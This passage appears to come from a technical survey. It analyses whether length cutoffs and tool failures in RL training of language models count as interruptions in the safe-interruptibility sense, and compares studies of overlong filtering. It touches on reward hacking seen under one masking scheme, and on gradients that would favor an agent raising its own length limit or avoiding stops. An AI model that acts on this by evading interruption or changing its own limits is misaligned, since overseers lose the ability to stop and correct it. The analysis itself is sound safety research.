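| θ below 1 but rising to 1 | Only if the designer arranges it | Only if the designer arranges it | Only if the designer arranges it |

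### What carries over

The definition of safe interruptibility applies to all three descriptions. Orseau and Armstrong stated it for agents with arbitrary histories, before they introduced tables or communicating states. It requires little in the bandit description, because the episode contains no earlier choice for an interruption to distort.

The negative results carry over to the token-level and turn-level MDPs. They need much weaker support than the positive ones, since a single counterexample shows that a kind of learner is not safely interruptible in general. The careful and quick methods provide a counterexample for any learner that ends up maximizing the reward it collects under interruptions. Policy gradient moves toward maximizing that reward even when the trainer masks the forced tokens, for the same reason that the robot learned to take the detour. This doesn't prove that a large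 network will reach the policy with the highest reward.

The positive results carry over only in theory. A Q-learner with a table covering every possible text, a length limit, recurring prompts and unlimited time would be safely interruptible, but no one can run it. The 2016 theorem for general environments also covers the token-level MDP if a program fixes the order of the prompts and γ is below 1, because appending a token and running a checker are deterministic and computable. The theorem doesn't require communicating states, but it applies to an agent that no one can build.

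He, Ye and colleagues come closest to a practical learner with the right kind of update. They prove that in a tree with deterministic steps and a final reward of 0 or a fixed positive amount, learning the values of a policy that picks every token uniformly at random is enough to find a correct answer. The value of a token is then the chance that random writing after it ends in a correct answer. This is zero only if no correct continuation exists, so a model that always takes the token with the highest value reaches a correct answer whenever there is one.

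In their test case, a sequence has three letters from A to D, and four sequences, including ACD, earn a reward. The letter A is worth 1/16 at the start, because only one of its 16 continuations succeeds. If an interruption forces a second A after the first, Sarsa's value for the opening A falls to 0 as θ rises to 1. The random-policy value stays at 1/16, because its update averages over all possible next letters instead of using the one that occurred. With a table and enough exploration, this learner would therefore be unaffected by interruptions, as Q-learning is.

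Their practical method, ROVER, replaces the table with the language model's own parameters. On competition math problems, it raised the average share solved at the first attempt by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods. But ROVER applies the final reward to each token of the response. If an interruption ruins the answer, the tokens before it receive a lower reward, so the update depends on θ again and the result for the table no longer applies.

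### Four questions to ask about an event

Whether the theorems have anything to say about a particular event in training depends on these questions:

1. Was the action replaced, or only its consequence? One can check by fixing the state and the action that was carried out. If the event still changes the probability of what comes next, or the reward, it belongs to the environment, and every learner discussed so far will take it into account. The warehouse robot's shutdown passes this test if the record says "shut down" and fails it if the record says that the robot carried a box and earned nothing.

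2. Does the uninterrupted continuation still sometimes occur? If an override always happens at a certain point, the model gets no evidence about what its own action would have led to. Even rare exceptions help. With eight responses per prompt, half of which reach that point, an override that works 99% of the time leaves one uninterrupted continuation for every 25 prompts.

3. What does the training record show? The trainer may have the executed action, the proposed one, or both, with or without a mark that shows who chose it. A forced token without such a mark looks like the model's own choice, and the model may learn to imitate it. The record must also show how the return was computed, because masking a forced token leaves its effect on the return of earlier tokens.

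4. Should the trained model act as if the event will not recur? Safe interruptibility is a goal only where the answer is yes. In the gridworld tests, the designers wanted the agent to disregard the off switch but to take account of the whisky, although both changed its actions. Whether the event will in fact recur is a separate matter: an operator may keep using an off switch for years and still want a model that never plans around it.

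## Whether a length cutoff is an interruption

Trainers usually set a maximum response length, and their software stops any response that reaches it. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) set a limit of 4,096 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic error and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was testing small primes and had got to 43 when it hit the limit. A checker that looks for a final answer gives the second and third responses the same reward, 0, although nobody knows how the third would have ended.

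### The cutoff in the 2016 notation

In the token-level MDP, one can write the cutoff as an interruption. The initiation function I is 1 when the text has L tokens and no end marker, and 0 everywhere else. The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ always writes the end marker, and θ is 1 from the first training step. At the limit, the interruptible policy therefore gives the end marker a probability of

1 × 1 × 1 + (1 − 1 × 1) × π(end marker | s) = 1

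A length cutoff fits Orseau and Armstrong's definition of an interruption. The designers fix the condition in advance, and it depends only on the text so far, not on the token the model would have written next.

A length cutoff replaces only the action if the checker judges a text the same way whoever ended it. A forced end marker then has the same result as one the model produces in the same place. But some trainers give 0 to every truncated response, as the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes. A text that already contains the right answer then earns 1 if the model ends it and 0 if the software does, and this difference in reward belongs to the environment. Such texts can be common. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, 31.8% of truncated responses were correct after heuristics and extra passes extracted answers from the unfinished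 text, compared with 99.0% of responses that finished.

A length cutoff leaves a simpler training record than most interruptions because software that only stops a response adds no tokens to it. The model produced every token in the record, so there is nothing to mask, and the trainer only needs a flag that shows which responses hit the limit. The records that Jiang and colleagues used do not distinguish a response that finished on exactly the last permitted token from one that the limit stopped there.

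### No text beyond the limit

The theorems of Orseau and Armstrong fail here because they need θ to start below 1, and a length cutoff takes effect every time.

Suppose we train a tabular Q-learner on a problem that a certain method cannot solve within L tokens. At the limit, the only action ever taken is the end marker, which earns 0. The table also has entries for continuing with other tokens, which are never updated. Q-learning takes the maximum over all these entries and passes it back to earlier tokens. The method's opening tokens therefore end up with a value of 0 if every entry started at 0, but a value of 1 if every entry started at 1 and γ is 1. The estimate depends on the initial values because the data include no longer responses.

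A trainer could meet the condition by letting a few responses continue past the limit. If θ were 0.99 and I were 1 at every length from L onward, each further token would be allowed with probability 0.01, and the chance of getting ten more would be 0.01¹⁰. The trainer should therefore set I to 1 only at exactly L tokens, so that a single draw determines whether a response continues, and one in a hundred of those that reach L does. This is enough for Q-learning in principle. A policy-gradient trainer would also have to leave out the responses that the limit stopped and give each response that continued past it a weight of 100, which makes the update unbiased but very noisy.

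Without discounting, the convergence argument for language models relied on a maximum length to guarantee that every response ends. If the cutoff is an interruption that the learner should disregard, the uninterrupted task needs some other, larger limit to guarantee that responses end.

### The limit as part of the task

Another reading is that the cutoff replaces nothing and the task is to give a correct answer within L tokens. The usual formal definition supports this reading. Samineni and colleagues describe an episode as ending at the end marker or at the maximum length, which makes the limit a property of the environment. The contextual bandit formulation allows only this reading.

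Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, write the reward for this task as

R_L(x, y) = 1 if y is correct and has at most L tokens, and 0 otherwise

Let C_L(x) be the set of responses to prompt x that earn the 1. The probability of success is the sum of their probabilities:

J_L(φ) = Σ π(y | x), over all y in C_L(x)

The set does not depend on the model's parameters, and ∇π equals π ∇ log π, so

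∇J_L(φ) = Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x), over all y in C_L(x)
= E[R_L(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The last line is the average REINFORCE update when truncated responses score 0, so that update is the exact gradient of the probability of answering correctly within L tokens. Davis and Recht (2025) prove the same identity for any set of correct answers in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. Their proof covers this case because the length condition only makes the set smaller.

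A baseline leaves this average unchanged, as it does without a limit. The formula for policy gradient under interruptions also gives the same result, because the expected return with the cutoff included is J_L. REINFORCE treats a truncated response that scores 0 the same way whether or not the cutoff counts as an interruption, but the distinction matters for deciding whether the result is what the trainer wanted.

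The Skywork report says that giving truncated responses a reward of zero may introduce bias, since their outcome is unknown. The zeros do introduce bias if the goal is success without a limit, because J_L leaves out correct responses longer than L, but not if the goal is success within L tokens. The two success rates can differ by at most the share of truncated responses. In *PAEC* (2026), where a shortage of computing power led to a limit of 3,072 tokens, that share was about a tenth at the start of training. But even when the two success rates are close, their gradients can point in different directions.

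For GRPO, "exact" needs qualifying. Davis and Recht show that, with very large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of success. For a single prompt, this is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/√(p(1 − p)). Because that factor varies between prompts, it changes how much each one counts. With groups of ordinary size, the estimates are also biased, and *DLER* (2025) reports that tighter length limits increase the bias. Dividing each response's contribution by its length changes the objective again.

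### A short method and a long one

Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways. The short method always fits within the length limit and succeeds 60% of the time. The long method always succeeds if it finishes, but half of its responses reach the limit first and score 0. The short method's average score is then 0.6, and the long method's is 0.5.

REINFORCE therefore moves the model toward the short method, just as it moved the robot toward the detour. Without a limit, the long method would be worth 1, and training would move the model toward it. With the limit, training moves the model toward the long method only if more than 60% of the long responses finish in time.

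The example assumes that the long method always succeeds eventually, which a trainer could not learn from these data. Jiang and colleagues treat truncated responses as right-censored, a statistical term meaning that observation stopped before the event of interest occurred. Their model gives the probability, at each token budget, that a response has finished correctly, finished incorrectly, or not finished. For the long method at the limit, these probabilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so its success rate without a limit could be anything from 0.5 to 1. If fewer than a fifth of the unfinished responses would have succeeded, the short method is better with or without the limit, and giving the unfinished responses zero reward has not led training to favor the worse method.

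Two studies offer some evidence of how truncated responses would have ended. When Jiang and colleagues fitted their model to ten language-model configurations on the MATH problems, the rate of correct completions rose early and then fell in all ten. A response that was already long was therefore less likely to reach a correct answer in its next stretch of tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared limits of about 32,000 and 64,000 tokens for a small reasoning model and found similar shares of truncated responses. Most responses that passed the first limit also passed the second, so doubling the limit let few of them finish. However, most of the stronger models that Jiang and colleagues tested ran out of tokens more often than they gave wrong answers, so unknown outcomes make up much of their apparent failure rate.

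### When the model should prepare

A cutoff at a fixed length resembles the nightly shutdown that Orseau and Armstrong left as an open problem, because the agent may do better by preparing for it. If the limit will also apply when people use the model, the safe interruptibility that the theorems guarantee would be a defect. The learner would choose the long method, as if no cutoff would ever occur again, and would succeed 50% of the time instead of 60%.

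The model could also start with the long method and write down its best guess if it has not finished shortly before the limit. If such guesses are right 30% of the time, this plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, more than either method alone.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a similar problem. A car in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. At each step, staying in line gives it a 50% chance of moving up one place. Overtaking raises that chance to 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. An agent that was given the remaining time learned to adjust how much risk it took as time ran down, while agents without this information could only learn a fixed choice for each position in the queue.

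Preparation of this kind is harmless because a shorter answer doesn't affect anyone's ability to stop the model. But the update doesn't depend on whether the preparation is harmless. If an agent could change the setting that controls L, raising L would make the long method worth 1, and the same gradient would favor changing the setting.

### Limits that belong to the task and limits that help training

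Pardo and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a time limit. In some tasks the agent has only a fixed time, and the limit is part of the environment. Other tasks have no natural end, and the trainer cuts episodes short so that the agent sees more varied situations.

They argue that when the limit is part of the task, the agent must be able to tell how much time is left. In their smallest example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but after the jump it loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last step. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can do no better than never jump, whether it uses REINFORCE or a method that estimates values.

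The length of the text shows how many tokens a language model has used. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough to determine the time remaining if the limit never changes. If the trainer varies the limit L without stating it in the prompt, the same text can have different values. For example, a text of 3,000 tokens has 72 left under a limit of 3,072 and 5,192 under a limit of 8,192.

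Where the limit only helps training, treating it as the end of the task teaches the wrong behavior. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward in episodes of 300 steps. The version that could see the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued. Their remedy changes the target that the value estimate moves toward when time runs out. Instead of the last reward r alone, it becomes

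r + γ V(s′)

where s′ is the state in which the episode stopped. The learner thus counts the rewards that it could still have expected. Trained in this way on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million.

The remedy works for the robot because its state doesn't include the time step. Its position and speed at step 200 are much like those at step 50, so the training data contains plenty of examples of what comes next. For a language model, a text of L tokens occurs only at the cutoff, so a critic has to extrapolate from shorter texts to estimate its value, unless some responses continue past the cutoff.

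*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a method in which responses continue after a length cutoff. Each training step generates at most 8,000 more tokens of a response, so that the hardware doesn't sit idle while the longest responses finish. Unfinished responses stay in the batch and resume at the next step, up to 24,000 tokens. The policy learns from the new tokens immediately. To account for the missing remainder, the method assumes that the next state has the same value as the last one the critic evaluated. The critic learns only from finished responses and their actual rewards.

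Suppose every response by the long method finishes within 24,000 tokens and the critic is accurate. The critic assigns a value of 1 to the long opening, 0.6 to the short one and 0.8 to the prompt. The long opening therefore gets a credit of +0.2, even if the response is still unfinished at the end of the step, and the short opening gets −0.2. With a hard cutoff that scored unfinished responses as zero, the average credits would be −0.05 for the long opening and +0.05 for the short one.

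### When the limit in use differs from the limit in training

Whether the model should act as if the cutoff will not recur depends on the limit people will set when they use it. Assume a low limit, at which half of the long responses finish, and a high one, at which all of them do. Training at the low limit produces a model that uses the short method, and training at the high limit produces one that uses the long method. Their success rates are:

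| | Used at the low limit | Used at the high limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the low limit | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trained at the high limit | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If training and use share the same limit, zero is the right score for a response that is cut off, and the model should take account of the cutoff. If the trainer chose the low limit only to save computing power, the model loses 0.4 when it later gets more room. Like the warehouse robot, it has adapted to a stop that its designers regard as external to the task. The theorems don't prevent this, because policy gradient includes the stop in the return and even Q-learning has no data from beyond it. A model trained with the high limit and used with the low one loses only 0.1 here, but it would lose more if fewer of the long responses fitted within the low limit.

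In practice, the loss from a low training limit can be small. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 3,500 tokens to shorten its responses, then tested it with a higher limit on AIME25, a set of competition problems. It solved 40.0% of the problems with responses averaging 4,039 tokens, while the original model solved 38.6% with responses averaging 14,478 tokens. The trained model evidently had not learned to stop at 3,500 tokens, and most of the original length had contributed little to accuracy on this test. The loss in the example occurs only if the long method is really better.

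A trainer who doesn't know which limit users will set can vary L during training and state it in the prompt. The model can then learn to use the short method when the limit is low, with a success rate of 0.6, and the long method when it is high, with a success rate of 1.0. L1, a method that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, similarly trains a model to meet a length the user specifies.

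## What training runs do with truncated responses

A trainer who keeps one length limit for every prompt still has to decide how to score the responses that hit it. Many trainers score them as wrong answers. Others take off more points as a response gets closer to the limit, or leave truncated responses out of the update, which is called overlong filtering. Five studies from March 2025 to September 2026 tried one or more of these methods. Their results differ on whether filtering helps, and two of them found that one form of it makes truncation more common.

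### Scoring truncated responses as failures

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and a score of 0 for truncated responses. At first, the limit cut off about 40% of responses. Over the next 100 steps, training accuracy rose mainly because the model finished more of its responses, while accuracy among the finished responses fell sharply.

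The report separates the two effects with an identity. Let C be the event that a response finishes within the limit and R its reward. For each prompt, the probability of success within the limit is

J_L = P(C) × E[R | C]

where E[R | C] is the success rate among finished responses. If 60% of responses finish and half of those are correct, J_L is 0.30. If training raises the first number to 90% while the second slips to 45%, J_L rises to 0.405. The lower accuracy among finished responses doesn't have to mean that the model reasons worse. Some responses that used to run past the limit now finish, and if they answer harder problems, they pull the average down.

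The Skywork team found that learning to write shorter responses under a short limit did not hurt the model later. After the 8K stage, they tested the model on AIME24, the 2024 problems of an American mathematics competition, with a 32K limit. It was about as accurate as before training, with responses averaging 5,400 tokens instead of 12,500. When the team raised the training limit, response length and accuracy both increased, so the model's adaptation to the cutoff was reversible. In a separate comparison, one run had a 16K limit throughout, and another had 8K for the first 540 steps and 16K afterward. Both ended near 60% on AIME24, and the second saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

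### A penalty that grows with length

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposes a gradual penalty. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, plus a term that depends on the number of tokens, |y|:

- 0, if |y| is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − |y|)/4,096, if |y| is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, beyond that

Generation stops at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens receives a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that ends on the last permitted token receives 0. A short wrong answer receives −1, and a response cut off at the limit before it gives an answer receives −2.

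Under plain scoring, a correct answer that ends just before the limit gets the same reward as a short one, so the model learns about the limit only from responses that hit it. The gradual penalty lets it also learn from responses that end just short of the limit. This penalty is part of the reward and applies to responses that were not cut off, so every learning algorithm would take it into account, even Q-learning.

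The penalty raised the AIME24 score of a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B from 38 to 41. ByteDance's researchers added their techniques one after another, so this is the gain over a model that already used the earlier ones. Each score averages 32 attempts at every problem. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for such an average on AIME24. The difference between two of these averages then has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the three-point gain could be partly luck, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

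### Leaving truncated responses out

The same researchers had first tried filtering, which masks the loss on truncated responses. They argued that a penalty for truncation can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which may give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. Filtering raised the AIME24 score from 30 to 36 and made training more stable.

In the earlier example, scoring truncated responses as 0 favored the short method over the long one. The short method always finishes and succeeds 60% of the time, while the long one always succeeds if it finishes but hits the limit half the time.

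Now suppose the trainer filters out truncated responses, and the model uses both methods equally often. Out of 100 responses, 50 are short, and 30 of these are correct. Another 25 are long and correct, and the last 25 are truncated. The trainer keeps 75 responses, of which 55 are correct, so the baseline is 55/75 = 0.733. The short responses get an average weight of 0.6 − 0.733 = −0.133 and the finished long ones get 1 − 0.733 = +0.267, so the update now favors the long method.

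A response that the trainer leaves out has zero weight, exactly as if its score had equaled the baseline. To the learner, the long method is therefore worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.733 = 0.867

Filtering in effect assumes that truncated responses would have succeeded at the baseline rate. In this example, the long method comes out ahead whenever that assumed rate is above 0.2, but whether it is better without a length limit depends on the true rate, which would also have to be above 0.2.

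So far, the example has assumed that every truncated response would have succeeded. If instead all of them would have failed, perhaps because the model was repeating itself, the long method is worth only 0.5, however high the limit. The trainer's records are the same in both cases, since nobody saw how the truncated responses would have ended. The baseline is still 0.733, and filtering still favors the long method, although it is now wrong to do so.

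| | Truncated responses would have succeeded | Truncated responses would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the long method without a limit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Value of the short method | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Better method without a limit | Long | Short |
| Method favored by scoring truncated responses as 0 | Short | Short |
| Method favored by filtering | Long | Long |

If the limit will also apply when people use the model, then in both columns the short method is better and filtering is wrong.

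### Which responses count toward the baseline

A trainer who filters has a second decision to make: whether truncated responses still count toward the baseline. The Skywork team compared both options under GRPO. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt, of which three finish with the right answer, one finishes with a wrong one, and four are truncated. Their weights are:

| | Each correct response | The wrong response | Each truncated response |
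|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Mask, truncated responses count in the average | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Mask, truncated responses don't count | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |

In the last row, the weights of the finished responses sum to zero, so the update favors correct finished responses over wrong ones but does not favor finishing. If all the finished responses to a prompt are correct, they each get zero weight, even if most of the group was truncated. In the second row, the finished responses have a total weight of +3.1, so the update still encourages the model to finish.

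When truncated responses didn't count in the average, accuracy among finished responses rose as intended, but the share of truncated responses climbed steadily and overall accuracy fell. The Skywork team called this a form of reward hacking. When truncated responses did count, the results were between those of the other two runs, and overall accuracy kept rising. In tests with a 32K limit, all three models had the same accuracy on AIME24, so the team dropped masking from its final method.

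*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in PPO, where a critic supplies the baseline. It compared no filtering, filtering only the policy's update ("actor-only"), and filtering both the policy's and the critic's updates ("joint").

Without filtering, a baseline has no effect on the average update because ∇ log π averages to zero over all responses. Over finished responses alone, it averages to ∇ log P(C), the direction that makes finishing more likely. Applying the quotient rule to E[R | C] then gives the average filtered update for a baseline b:

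E[(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x) | C] = ∇E[R | C] + (E[R | C] − b) ∇ log P(C)

The first term improves accuracy among responses that finish. The second changes how often responses finish, and its size and sign depend on the baseline.

A critic trained only on finished responses learns to predict E[R | C], the expected reward given completion. Using this prediction as b makes the second term zero, so joint filtering maximizes accuracy among finished responses, however few finish. A critic trained on all responses predicts E[R], which is lower if finished responses score better than average. The second term is then positive and encourages finishing. With no baseline and a score of 0 for truncated responses, the right side equals the gradient of J_L, divided by P(C). Filtering then does not change the gradient's direction, because the truncated responses already had zero weight.

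In the two-method example, the critic's prediction for the prompt is 0.733 under joint filtering and 0.55 under actor-only filtering. With actor-only filtering, the long method is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775 to the learner, which is still more than 0.6. Actor-only filtering weakens the preference for the long method but does not reverse it.

If joint filtering continues until the model uses only the long method, accuracy among finished responses rises from 73% to 100%, but the share of truncated responses rises from 25% to 50% and overall success drops from 55% to 50%. Someone who tracked only accuracy among finished responses would think that training was going well.

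Zhou and colleagues saw a more extreme form of this pattern when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Under joint filtering, the reward among finished responses improved while the share of truncated responses approached 100%. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Actor-only filtering was the most stable and reached the highest overall reward, but truncation also spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

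PPO's critic also estimates the value of partial responses, and with joint filtering those estimates leave out the risk of truncation. Suppose a response is close to the length limit and only 5% of its possible continuations finish in time, but 80% of those are correct. A critic trained on all responses would predict 0.04, while one trained only on finished responses would predict 0.8. Zhou and colleagues note that their formula for whole responses need not hold exactly once each token has its own baseline.

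### The footnote about removed histories

Orseau and Armstrong anticipated this kind of problem in a footnote to the warehouse example. They wrote that removing interrupted histories, or otherwise altering the training examples, is also likely to introduce a bias. They linked to *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a note with an example in which deleting the interrupted episodes leads the agent to prefer the action that gets it interrupted.

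Joint filtering has the same structure. The trainer deletes responses because of how they ended, so the critic learns the value of an action only from the responses that were kept. Deleting the long responses that reached the length limit makes the long method look as if it always works. The rising truncation in the Skywork and EasyPPO experiments corresponds to the rising number of interruptions in the note.

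The note adds that the same bias occurs even when interruptions are random, with a constant probability just below 1, so that the agent still visits every state infinitely often. A length limit that let a few responses continue would therefore not make filtering safe. The pruning that El Mhamdi and colleagues proved harmless drops single steps whose interruption was independent of the outcome, whereas overlong filtering drops whole responses because they reached the length limit at the end.

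But the footnote does not imply that keeping every response avoids bias. The warehouse robot that stayed inside had learned from a complete record.

### Why the studies disagree

The most systematic comparison across limits comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage, they started two runs from the same model, one with filtering and one without. Filtering clearly helped at 8K, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of responses. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the run without filtering did better.

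The last result is less certain than the first. Without filtering, the model scored 71.4 on AIME24 and 63.5 on AIME25, compared with 70.2 and 62.3 with filtering. Each score is an average over 64 attempts. Liu, Yang and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.7 points for the AIME24 average, so the 1.2-point gap there is only slightly larger than the typical error in a difference between two such averages. The model also scored higher without filtering on two sets of programming problems, by 1.5 and 2.9 points.

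They explain the result at 32K by the unfiltered model's shorter responses, which fit the 32K test limit more easily. When they raised the limit to 64K, the unfiltered model's lead shrank to 0.6 points on AIME24 and 0.3 on AIME25, as expected if this explanation is right, but it kept leads of 1.0 and 3.0 points on the programming problems. These results count against the claim, which they attribute to DeepCoder's developers, that filtering prepares a model for longer responses than it saw in training.

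The trend across stages arises partly because a higher limit truncates fewer responses. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed baseline, filtering can change the average update by at most twice the share of truncated responses times the largest contribution of any single response. This bound is 0.6 times that contribution when 30% of responses are truncated, and 0.04 times when 2% are.

The limit also affects which responses get truncated. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3-8B and its base version with several limits. Filtering helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K. They found that the responses truncated at 20K were mostly text that repeated itself or never ended, while the 8K limit had also cut off many responses that were still reasoning normally. These two groups correspond roughly to the columns of the table above, since most of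 the repetitive or endless responses would have failed anyway and the others might have succeeded.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also report that filtering lowered the share of repetitive, unending text among truncated responses, and suggest that filtering helps the model learn when to stop. But at 20K the filtered models wrote longer responses, so the limit may have cut off more normal reasoning. That would also lower the share of repetitive text, even if the amount stayed the same.

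The Skywork result is harder to reconcile with these two studies. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit they saw at 8K largely to the short limit. The Skywork team also used 8K, with even more truncation at the start, but saw no benefit in tests at 32K. The two teams started from different models and used different problems, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

The choice of baseline may explain why some filtered runs failed badly and others didn't. *DAPO* describes filtering as masking the loss, and its formula for the group average includes every response, as does the formula in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. If both teams kept truncated responses in the average when they filtered, their method matches the Skywork mask that did not increase truncation. In the Skywork and EasyPPO experiments that failed, truncated responses were left out of both the loss and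 the baseline.

| Study | Starting model | Training limit | Result of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | 16K, plus a 4K margin | AIME24 score rose from 30 to 36 |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8K | No gain in tests at 32K; truncation rose if truncated responses didn't count in the average |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Their own 7B model | 8K, 16K, 24K, 32K | Clear gain, smaller gain, no difference, slight loss |
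| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and its base version | 8K to 20K | Large gain at 8K, much smaller at 20K |
| Zhou and colleagues, programming | Qwen3.5-9B | 32K | Joint filtering failed; actor-only did best but was unstable |
| Zhou and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 8K | Joint filtering failed; actor-only did worse than no filtering |

The last row suggests that actor-only filtering isn't a general solution. On mathematics, the filtered run initially performed about as well as the unfiltered run, then collapsed. Its best AIME24 score was 60.7, compared with 64.1 without filtering. This was at 8K, where two of the other studies found that filtering helped. Those studies didn't use a critic, and Zhou and colleagues attribute much of PPO's instability to how the critic responds to noisy rewards.

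Zhou and colleagues' own method, EasyPPO, combines actor-only filtering with two changes to how the critic learns. It gives less weight to prompts whose rewards vary widely, and it updates the critic on smaller batches so that an extreme response affects fewer others. It scored 65.5 on AIME24 and did not collapse in any of the tasks. Most of these comparisons used one run per method. Zhou and colleagues repeated only the test on the programming problems, where two of three runs with actor-only filtering collapsed and none of the three EasyPPO runs did.

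The training stage also matters because an early loss can lead to a later gain. In the Nvidia experiments, the 8K stage lowered the AIME25 score from 48.4 to 44.6 while the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000. The 16K stage then raised the score to 56.7, while a model that skipped the 8K stage reached only 51.8. Liu, Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to reason more compactly under the short limit, which helped once it had more room. At the end of the first stage, the low limit would have looked like a mistake. The problems also got harder from stage to stage, so the limit alone may not explain the trend in the effect of filtering.

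### Stops that do not depend on the response

In all five studies, the model could avoid the cutoff by writing less. When truncated responses counted as failures, the Skywork model learned to write less within 100 steps. This is direct evidence that policy-gradient training can teach a language model to avoid a stop that lowers its reward. It doesn't show whether a model would avoid a stop by other means, such as changing the limit, because none of these models had other means available.

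The results also have little bearing on stops that are unrelated to the response. Suppose an operator stops 30% of responses at random, regardless of the method the model uses, and the rest finish. If stopped responses score 0, the long method is worth 0.7 and the short one 0.42, so the update still favors the long method, as it would without the stops. Filtering out the stopped responses introduces no bias either, because the model can't affect P(C), so ∇ log P(C) is zero and the choice of baseline doesn't matter.

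When stops occur at random times, longer responses are more likely to be stopped. Suppose the short method takes 1,000 tokens and the long one 10,000. If each token carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stop, the short method finishes about 90% of the time and the long one about 37%. With stopped responses scored as 0, the short method is worth 0.54 and the long one 0.37, so the model learns to be brief. Filtering out stopped responses favors the long method, which is right provided the model should act as if the stops will not recur. The stops hit correct and incorrect responses of the same length equally often, so the responses that finish are a fair sample of each method.

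An operator who reads along and stops responses that are going wrong creates the opposite problem. Suppose a risky method succeeds half the time and the operator stops 80% of its failures. Out of 100 attempts, the trainer keeps 50 successes and 10 failures, so the method appears to succeed 83% of the time. Joint filtering would teach the model to prefer it over a method that succeeds 60% of the time and never needs stopping.

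## Whether a tool failure is an interruption

A language model that can use tools writes part of an answer, calls a search engine, a code runner or a shell (a program that executes typed commands), reads the result and continues. Tools add new ways for a run to go wrong. A search may return an error, a program may take too long, the machine that runs the tools may crash, or the harness (the software that passes calls and results between the model and the tools) may reject a call.

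### Training over several turns

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The model writes a query between two markers. The software then pauses generation, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text, and the model continues from there. A run ends when the model gives an answer or after four actions. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference.

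Let Sₖ be the conversation before turn k, lₖ what the model writes in that turn, and fₖ the tool's reply. The probability of a run is then a product over the turns:

P(run | x) = Πₖ π(lₖ | Sₖ) · P(fₖ | Sₖ, lₖ)

Plain text generation has only the first kind of factor, which is why we can treat a whole response as a single action. Keeping the bandit description with tools would require defining the action as a complete plan that specifies what the model will write after every possible tool reply. If each call can either work or fail, a plan for four turns covers 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations, but a run passes through only four of them, so the trainer never observes the whole plan.

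The turn-level MDP avoids this problem because it lets the next state depend on an uncertain reply. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train models to solve math problems with Python and place a token-level MDP inside each turn.

Zhang calls the turn-level process partially observable because the transcript omits facts such as the current state of a server. He shows that records of text, actions and rewards may then not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. In his example, a hidden fact is true half the time, the action always matches it, and the reward is always 1. These records are consistent with one action being better than the other by ½ on average, and also with it being worse by ½. A model given only the transcript can't match its calls to a hidden fact, so its own random choices still give a fair comparison. The problem arises when someone who can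 see the server chooses the calls, such as the operator who replaces calls that are about to fail.

### Masking the tool's text

The training record includes the tool's replies, although the model didn't choose them. Trainers therefore mask them, as they would mask forced actions. Without the mask, rewarding a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write the search results itself. In Search-R1, the search results can be 500 tokens long, the same as the limit on a response, so this error can affect much of the text.

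Jin and colleagues trained two models with and without the mask and tested them on seven sets of questions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% accuracy with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with it and 26.2% without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains with a simulated search engine, reports a smaller difference for another 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without it.

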